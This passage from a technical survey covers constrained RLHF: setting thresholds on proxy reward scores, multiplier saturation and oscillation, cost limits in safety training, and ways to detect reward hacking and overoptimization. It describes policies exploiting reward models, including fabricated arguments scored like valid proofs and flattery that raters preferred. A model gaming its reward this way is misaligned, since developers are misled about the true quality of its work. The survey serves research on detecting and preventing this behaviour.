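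| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 0.67 (the peak) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 100% |

A threshold 10% above the peak raises the KL divergence by 21% but lowers the gold score by only 1%. The multiplier rises steadily through the peak, so a developer can use it to tell how hard a threshold is to meet, but not whether the threshold is a proxy point.

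The direction of the errors matters too. If one threshold is a fraction a too high and the other a fraction b too high, with negative values for thresholds that are too low, the invented surface loses

(a² + b² + ab) / 3

of its peak value. Two errors of 10% in the same direction lose 1%, but one threshold 10% too high and the other 10% too low lose only 0.3%, because the components are partly redundant and one makes up for the other. When each component makes the other more useful (a last term of +xy/2), errors in opposite directions are the more expensive kind, at 3% against 1%.

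### Why 10% was a large error

The 1% estimate assumes that training starts from a score of zero. METEOR and intent scores start well above zero, so 10% of a threshold is much more than 10% of the distance that training covers. In the single-reward sweeps, METEOR ranged from about 0.18 to 0.23 and intent from about 0.44 to 0.50. If the policy started near the bottom of these ranges, METEOR had to rise about 0.05 to reach its threshold, and intent about 0.04. Moving the thresholds by 10% shifted them by 0.023 and 0.048, which is nearly half the distance for METEOR and more than the whole distance for intent.

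On the invented surface, errors of half the distance on one component and the whole distance on the other lose 58% of the gain from training, so the visible losses in the experiment are consistent with a smooth peak. The losses at the lower thresholds need no further explanation, because the policy began with an intent score near the 0.432 threshold and ξ-PPO had hardly any room to improve it.

Another problem with the higher thresholds is that the policy probably could not reach them. In the sweeps, runs trained on a single reward without a KL penalty reached about 0.23 on METEOR and 0.50 on intent. The high setting required 0.253 and 0.528 at once, much like the unreachable pairs that delayed the threshold search.

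When a threshold can't be reached, the constraint stays violated and the multiplier keeps growing. The multiplier has no limit in theory, but in ξ-PPO its weight levels off at 1. If both weights reach 1, the weight on KL is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The policy then trains on the two rewards alone, with nothing to keep it near the initial policy, which is how the original sweeps produced overoptimization. So the run with high thresholds mostly shows what happens when the multipliers saturate, and it gives little evidence about how quickly quality falls just past the peak.

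A saturated multiplier is also slow to recover. The published algorithm multiplies each update by the slope of the function that bounds the multiplier. For tanh, the slope is 1 − m², which falls from 1 at m = 0 to 0.02 at m = 0.99. A multiplier at 0.99 therefore responds to an overshoot about fifty times more slowly than one near zero.

The limit on the weights can keep a component below its threshold even when the threshold is achievable. The effective strength of a component in training is the ratio of its weight to the weight on KL. If one multiplier is at its maximum and the other is at 0, the first component's ratio is 1/(2 − 1 − 0) = 1, and it can't go higher unless the other multiplier also rises. A component that needs a higher ratio will fall short of its threshold. The theory behind *CAPO* (2026), a method for optimising the prompts of language-model agents under constraints, similarly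 holds only if the cap on the multipliers is high enough to include the best values.

An error in one threshold can also affect the other components. Suppose two components each have a weight of 0.5, so the weight on KL is 1 and each component's weight relative to KL is 0.5. If the developer sets the first threshold too high and the first component's weight climbs to 1, the weight on KL drops to 0.5. The second component's weight relative to KL doubles to 1, although its threshold hasn't changed. Its own weight then has to fall to compensate.

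In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found another form of this coupling in GRPO. GRPO usually adds up the weighted rewards and then divides by their standard deviation within a group of responses. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the standard deviation, which changes the size of every other component's contribution. The researchers removed this effect by standardising each component separately before applying the multipliers. In a gridworld, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, the policies kept to their constraints better and performed the tasks as well or better.

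Girgis and colleagues also make thresholds easier to judge by defining them as rates of behaviour. In their gridworld, for example, the limits on stepping onto lava and running low on battery are both 1%. A developer can tell that 2% would be twice as permissive, but can't tell how much an increase in METEOR score from 0.23 to 0.253 matters without knowing the range. This approach works for behaviour that is either present or absent, but a graded helpfulness score would first need a cut-off.

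### Scores that never settle

A policy can also miss a correct threshold because its scores keep swinging around it, as happened with All-PPO. In one example run, the intent score swung widely around its threshold of 0.48 on a plot that covers scores from about 0.25 to 0.65. Averaging over several seeds can hide such swings because the runs rise and fall at different times.

All-PPO is especially prone to this because it both maximises and limits the same scores. The total weight on a component is its fixed weight α minus its multiplier μ. While the score is below the threshold, μ shrinks, the total weight is positive, and training raises the score. Once the score is above the threshold, μ grows until it exceeds α, and training lowers the score. At the threshold, α and μ nearly cancel, so the policy gets almost no signal to stay there.

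Moskovitz and colleagues report that oscillation is worst for thresholds near the middle of a reward's range. If the policy never reaches an upper limit, μ falls to zero and stays there. If the limit is near the bottom of the range, training pushes the score down the whole time. Only a limit near the middle makes training switch repeatedly between raising and lowering the score. Proxy points tend to fall in this middle region, because a reward that was useful over its whole range would not need one.

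The multiplier update adds to the problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a simple mathematical game, restated here with one score and one multiplier. Let x be the distance of the score from its threshold and z the distance of the multiplier from its correct value. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1z to x and subtracts 0.1x from z. The pair (x, z) spirals slowly outward, taking about 63 updates per turn. After 100 updates, it is 64% further from the solution than at the start.

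Over full cycles the errors largely cancel, which is why the standard guarantees cover only the average over training. But a developer deploys one policy, usually the last. On the invented surface, suppose both scores swing together by 50% on either side of the peak. Their averages are exactly at the proxy points, but the gold score averages 12.5% below its peak. If training stops at the end of a swing, the gold score is 25% below its peak, the same loss as setting both thresholds 50% too high.

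Making KL the main objective, as ξ-PPO and μ-PPO do, reduces the problem because each setting of the multipliers then has one best policy, which changes only slightly when the multipliers change slightly. The last policy is still not guaranteed to converge, because the Lagrangian remains linear in the multipliers.

Two remedies change the updates themselves:

- **Optimistic updates** anticipate the next gradient. A common version uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example above, this brings the pair about 40% closer to the solution over 100 updates instead of pushing it 64% further away. The authors of the convergence proof show that their optimistic method settles on the best policy in an idealised setting, and near it when the policy is a neural network.
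- **PID control** adds two terms to the multiplier. The ordinary update only accumulates past violations. The added terms respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing, so the multiplier can start falling before the score overshoots. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this reduces both oscillation and overshoot.

Moskovitz and colleagues used neither, though they suggested an optimistic method for future work. A simpler precaution is to save several late checkpoints and keep one whose scores are all close to their thresholds. If the gold score is low at such a checkpoint, the thresholds are a more likely cause than the oscillation.

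### Cost limits in safety training

Later studies have varied thresholds in language-model training and sampling, but most of these thresholds were limits on a harm score. Such a limit sets how much harm is acceptable, not the point where a reward model stops tracking true quality, so there is no peak in true quality to miss. Setting the limit too strictly reduces helpfulness, and setting it too loosely permits harm.

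*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows most clearly how the multiplier, λ, trades helpfulness against safety. The method leaves the language model unchanged and picks the response with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times cost from 20 candidates, where a lower cost means a safer response. The table shows its results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
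|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

A limit of −3 has no effect, because the most helpful responses already meet it. Tightening the limit further lowers the training objective (helpfulness minus a KL penalty), slowly at first and then steeply. Going from −4 to −4.25 lowers it by between 0.25 × 0.61 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 1.66 = 0.42 points, and going from −4.25 to −4.5 lowers it by between 0.42 and 4.3 points. These figures are rough, since the method deliberately uses multipliers on the high side. Still, the same error of 0.25 can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how close the limit is to the tightest one the model can meet. A sharp rise in the multiplier is a useful warning that the limit is getting close to that point.

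The measured effect of a multiplier also depends on the judge. With λ at 0, 0.6 and 2.0, scores from separate reward and cost models showed clear changes in helpfulness and harm, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harm ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it seems to have rated overall quality twice instead of separating the two. The differences may instead have been too small to matter much to a reader, but there is no way to tell which explanation is right without human ratings.

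In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) varied the limit while training a language model. A higher limit allows more harm.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

The overall pattern is as expected, but the sizes of the changes are surprising. Raising the limit by 0.2 lowered harmlessness by 8.1 points. Raising it by just 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, almost as much as the next increase of 0.1 did. One cost model controlled the training and another supplied the harmlessness scores, so their scales may differ, but a difference in scale can't explain such uneven changes.

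The short length of the runs is a more likely cause. Du and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, starting from a model that had already had safety training. In the run they plot, the multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once the cost drops below it. With so few steps, a slightly different limit can change when the multiplier starts to fall and leave the policy at a different stage of this cycle when training ends. The table also gives only one result for each limit, with no measure of variation between runs. These results are better evidence that short constrained runs are erratic than that a change of 0.005 in a limit matters in general.

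Copying a limit from one setting to another can do more harm than a small error. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a limit of −4 for its Llama model and 0.8 for its Qwen model because the two start from very different costs. A limit of 0.8 would have no effect on the Llama model. In simulated control tasks, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to every task. The policies still learned to run in the locomotion tasks, but in two others, pushing an object and pressing buttons, their rewards fell to near zero under every method tested. Most of these policies stayed close to the limit or below it, so a developer who checked only the constraint would have missed the failure.

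## Does holding the score at its proxy point keep quality from falling?

A correct threshold protects quality only if policies with the same proxy score also have the same gold score. Developers who use constrained training assume this. They find the score at which quality peaked in one set of runs, then train a new policy to reach that score in a different way. When an independent team tried this with learned reward models in 2025, the proxy score stayed near its threshold but the gold score kept changing. The test has several weaknesses, but in other experiments, too, policies with the same proxy score differed in quality.

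### Equal scores, unequal answers

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.5 points for each useful suggestion and, because its raters liked detail, 0.2 points for every 100 words. Three policies could then earn the same average score:

| Policy | Useful suggestions | Words | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 250 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 500 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 750 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |

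The sweep that set the threshold at 2.0 may have produced policy A, but a constrained run that ends with policy C also meets the threshold. A policy could also drift from A to C while its score stays at 2.0, and the constraint would not push it back.

Wang and colleagues use the term "equivalence classes" for behaviours that an evaluator scores alike. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same reward. A threshold on an average allows even more variety, because individual scores can differ as long as their average meets the threshold.

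ξ-PPO does have a way of choosing among policies with equal scores, since it looks for the one closest to the initial policy. In theory only one policy fits, a version of the initial policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(λ × proxy score). A run that reached this policy would keep a constant gold score. In practice, PPO only approximates it, and the multipliers keep moving.

### The 2025 test

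Dai, Chen and colleagues reported the test in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a gold model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained three proxies, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on these labels. Each proxy served as the only reward for a policy that started as Alpaca-7B.

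Dai and colleagues set the threshold at the most conservative proxy point from several sweeps with plain PPO. That they had to choose suggests the peaks did not coincide, though they don't report how far apart the peaks were. ξ-PPO then held the proxy score near this threshold, but they report that the gold score "continues to change". They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for when overoptimization begins.

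Response lengths support this conclusion. Constrained PPO was the most unstable of the methods compared, with lengths that varied unpredictably during training. If the average score holds steady while response length changes, the run is passing through different policies with the same score, much like A, B and C. Dai and colleagues don't make this connection.

They also don't give figures for the change in gold score or say whether it rose or fell. A change in either direction contradicts the assumption that equal proxy scores mean equal quality, but only a fall would mean that the threshold failed to prevent overoptimization. A fall is more likely, because they discuss constrained PPO alongside the methods that failed to stop overoptimization.

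There are other reasons for caution. Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), so they had less reason to make this one perform well. They also changed it by clipping the multipliers at −1 and 1, because with large batches and few updates the tanh function kept them high for too long after the policy had met its constraint. They report that the Lagrangian approach made training unstable, and the gold score might have settled in a longer run. They left constrained PPO out of a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o.

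The test also used a single reward, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues designed the method for composites. Each additional threshold rules out some policies. In the invented example, holding a separate length score at 250 words would exclude B and C. A composite with well-chosen components may therefore determine quality better than a single reward.

The original experiment has the opposite weakness. METEOR overlaps with half of the experiment's evaluation score, so holding METEOR in place also held part of that score in place. The 2025 test is closer to how developers train models now, and it gives them good reason to check the gold score after the proxy score reaches its threshold. It does not show how much quality they would lose by not checking.

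A more direct test would bring several policies to the same proxy score in different ways and compare their gold scores. The sweeps by Gao and colleagues come close to this test.

### The route to a score matters

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n gave better answers than PPO at low proxy scores, but PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Two policies with the same proxy score therefore differed in quality even though they started from the same model and used the same reward model.

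How a run reaches a given proxy score also matters within PPO. A KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score at a given KL divergence. A penalised run therefore reaches the same proxy score at a lower divergence than an unpenalised one, and before the peak its answers are worse. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the policy's movement away from the initial one, yet it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues do not know why. Without an explanation, a developer who changes PPO's settings between the sweep and the constrained run can't assume that the peak is still at the same proxy score.

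### Reusing a threshold

Reusing a threshold after retraining the reward model would save the considerable work of another sweep. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show why this is risky even when only the random seed changes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

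On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. In summarisation, for example, the 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed on optimised responses. The response that one model scored highest out of n got a lower score from the others, especially those with a different pretraining seed, and larger reward models showed the same gap. In both summarisation and dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. During PPO, their rankings of the policy's responses agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

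Eisenstein and colleagues did not locate proxy points. But if two equally accurate reward models reward different responses, the policies trained on each will make different mistakes, and there is no reason for quality to peak at the same score for both.

Retraining can also change the scale, because training on comparisons leaves a separate constant free for every prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

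Subtracting the initial policy's average score removes C's effect on a threshold, but only if the mix of prompts stays fixed. Suppose C is +1 for coding prompts and −1 for chat prompts. In a sweep with equal numbers of each, the constants average to zero. If the constrained run uses 80% coding prompts, the average score is 0.6 higher even though no answer has changed.

Eisenstein and colleagues largely remove this freedom by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² during training, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary agrees with its source, don't have this freedom. The scale of such a factuality score is therefore easier to carry over than that of a helpfulness score fitted to comparisons, although its peak may still move.

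A threshold may not carry over to a larger policy either. In the original sweep, the larger policy gave better answers overall but had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score. If its gold score is also higher at the peak, its proxy score at that point must be higher too. A threshold found on the small policy would then stop the larger policy's training before its gold score peaks. A KL limit would carry over better, as long as both policies train in the same way.

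### One average, many prompts

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) found in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* that median reward scores differed greatly across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model. They wanted to save computation by stopping sampling as soon as a response was good enough, but this variation meant that a fixed score could not define "good enough". They did not look for quality peaks, but a threshold on the average score faces the same difficulty.

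In an invented example, half the prompts are narrow and half are wide. The initial policy's scores on each prompt are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on narrow prompts and 1.5 on wide ones. Ideal constrained training applies the same λ to every prompt and raises a prompt's average score by λ times the variance of its scores, so the rise is nine times as large on wide prompts. Quality on every prompt in this example is x − x²/2, where x is the rise in that prompt's average score, so quality peaks at a rise of 1.

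| Threshold | Rise on narrow prompts | Rise on wide prompts | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise of 0.61 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Average rise of 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Rise of 1.00 on each kind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At an average rise of 1, wide prompts are far past their peak and have lost 64% of their best quality, while narrow prompts have hardly improved, even though the average looks exactly right. A sweep that measured average quality would put the proxy point at 0.61. This is the best single threshold here, but it still loses about two fifths of the quality that separate thresholds would reach.

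Kalayci and colleagues solve their scaling problem by judging each response against the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt. A developer could do something similar in training by sampling a few hundred responses to each prompt from the initial policy and recording where the new policy's scores fall among them. This method can't measure further gains once the policy beats every stored response. Logging the spread of score gains across prompts takes less compute. If the average is steady while the largest gains keep growing, the scores on some prompts are probably moving past the point where quality peaks.

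### Warning signs that need no gold score

Other measurements can show that a policy is changing while its proxy score stays the same. None of them measures quality.

| Signal | What sets it off | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Any change in the policy, good or bad | The initial policy's probabilities |
| Unsupported tokens | Wording that the reward model's training data make very unlikely | A reward model that also predicts tokens |
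| Latent outliers | Responses unlike the initial policy's in features that affect preference | A reward model with an information bottleneck |
| Error-bound stopping rule | Too little proxy gain for the distance moved | A limit on how wrong the proxy can be |

#### KL divergence

Tracking KL divergence takes almost no extra computation, because many training recipes already compute it. It measures how much a model has changed, but not in what way. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal without raising KL divergence much.

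A large KL divergence does not prove that quality has fallen. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to its best-of-n choices while still predicting the human preferences. A policy trained on it with no KL penalty moved far from the dataset, yet wrote summaries about as good as those from leading methods, or better. Dai and colleagues similarly found that BSPO avoided overoptimization at KL divergences larger than those at which ordinary KL-penalised training failed.

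KL divergence is more informative in a constrained run. Once the score reaches its threshold, ξ-PPO should move the policy back towards the initial one. If KL divergence rises instead while the proxy score stays flat, training is moving between policies with equal proxy scores, and a developer has good reason to collect some gold scores.

#### Tokens the reward model has not seen

BSPO is based on the idea that a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Dai and colleagues kept the reward model's ability to predict the next token and trained it both to score and to imitate the responses in the preference data. They count a token as unsupported if the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less at that point in the response. They report that including next-token prediction hardly affected the accuracy of the scores and needed little extra memory or computation.

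The signal was tested by pairing responses from three PPO runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the PPO response had only supported tokens, but on 58% to 62% when it had an unsupported one, where guessing would give 50%. In conventional training, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply alongside overoptimization.

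Longer answers raise this number even if their wording is no more unusual. If 0.5% of all tokens are unsupported, a 100-token answer contains at least one 39% of the time and a 400-token answer 87% of the time. The share of unsupported tokens is therefore a better measure than the count when answer lengths are changing.

The signal also misses mistakes that the reward model learned from its training data. If raters preferred flattery, flattering answers are well supported in that data, so the signal doesn't flag them. Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is reliable on familiar responses. They add that a very unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

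Instead of setting a threshold, BSPO uses the signal during training. It assigns a very low value to unsupported tokens, so the policy learns to avoid them while otherwise maximizing the proxy score. Proxy and gold scores both rose for all three proxies. When GPT-4o compared responses, the final BSPO policy won 62% of its comparisons with the initial model, while the final PPO policy won 47%. Dai and colleagues leave extending BSPO to several rewards for future work.

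#### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model turns each response into a list of internal numbers before scoring it. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences (an information bottleneck). Overoptimized responses appeared as outliers in the resulting compressed space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a statistical test.

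They describe the initial policy's responses by their average μ and covariance matrix Σ in this space. The distance of a new response s from them is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as larger if the initial responses vary little in that direction. Suppose two independent dimensions have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. A shift of 2 gives a distance of 4 along the narrow dimension and only 1 along the wide one. If the initial responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and in two dimensions only 1% of them have a distance above 3.03. The test would flag the shift along the narrow dimension but not the one along the wide dimension.

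The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of responses that the test flags. With a 1% cut-off, the test should flag about 1% of the initial policy's responses, and a rise in that share during training suggests reward hacking. Miao and colleagues propose using it to decide when to stop training early. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward-hacked lay much further out than normal responses.

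GPT-4 looked for common patterns of reward hacking, so this agreement doesn't show that the test would catch an unfamiliar one. A developer also can't simply add the test to an existing standard reward model, because *InfoRM* reports that outliers in such a model's internal space were not always overoptimized. The test needs the special reward model, but once that model has been trained, the calculation takes little compute.

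#### Stopping when gains become too small

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward never falls, given an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree.

In an environment with a finite number of situations and actions, a policy can be written as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is then an arrow, and the policy's average reward rises as the point moves in the direction of the arrow. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures their disagreement. Suppose a developer knows that this angle is at most θ, and that training is currently moving the point at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow. In the worst case the true reward's arrow is at φ + θ to the movement. The true reward still rises if this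 sum is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the largest gain possible. It starts at 1 and falls as training runs into the limits of what any policy can do. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the gain has fallen to 17% of its maximum. If θ is 30° it must stop at 50%, and if θ is 60° at 87%. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round and continues only while the gain is too small.)

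In small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the stopping rule, it never fell. But the rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the developer's limit on the angle could start to decline. If that limit is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

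The rule is not yet practical for language models because each partial response counts as a separate situation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Measuring the proxy gain against the square root of the KL divergence would be easy but would probably give little warning, because proxy scores in the original sweep kept growing roughly in proportion to this square root.

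The geometry still helps explain a constrained run. Once the proxy score stays at its threshold, any further movement is at right angles to the proxy's arrow, so cos φ is zero and the condition fails unless the proxy is perfect. The true reward can then fall by as much as the distance moved times sin θ times the length of the true reward's arrow. Quality is therefore safest when the reward model is accurate and the policy moves little after reaching the threshold. But ξ-PPO has to keep moving the policy after that to find the one closest to the initial policy.
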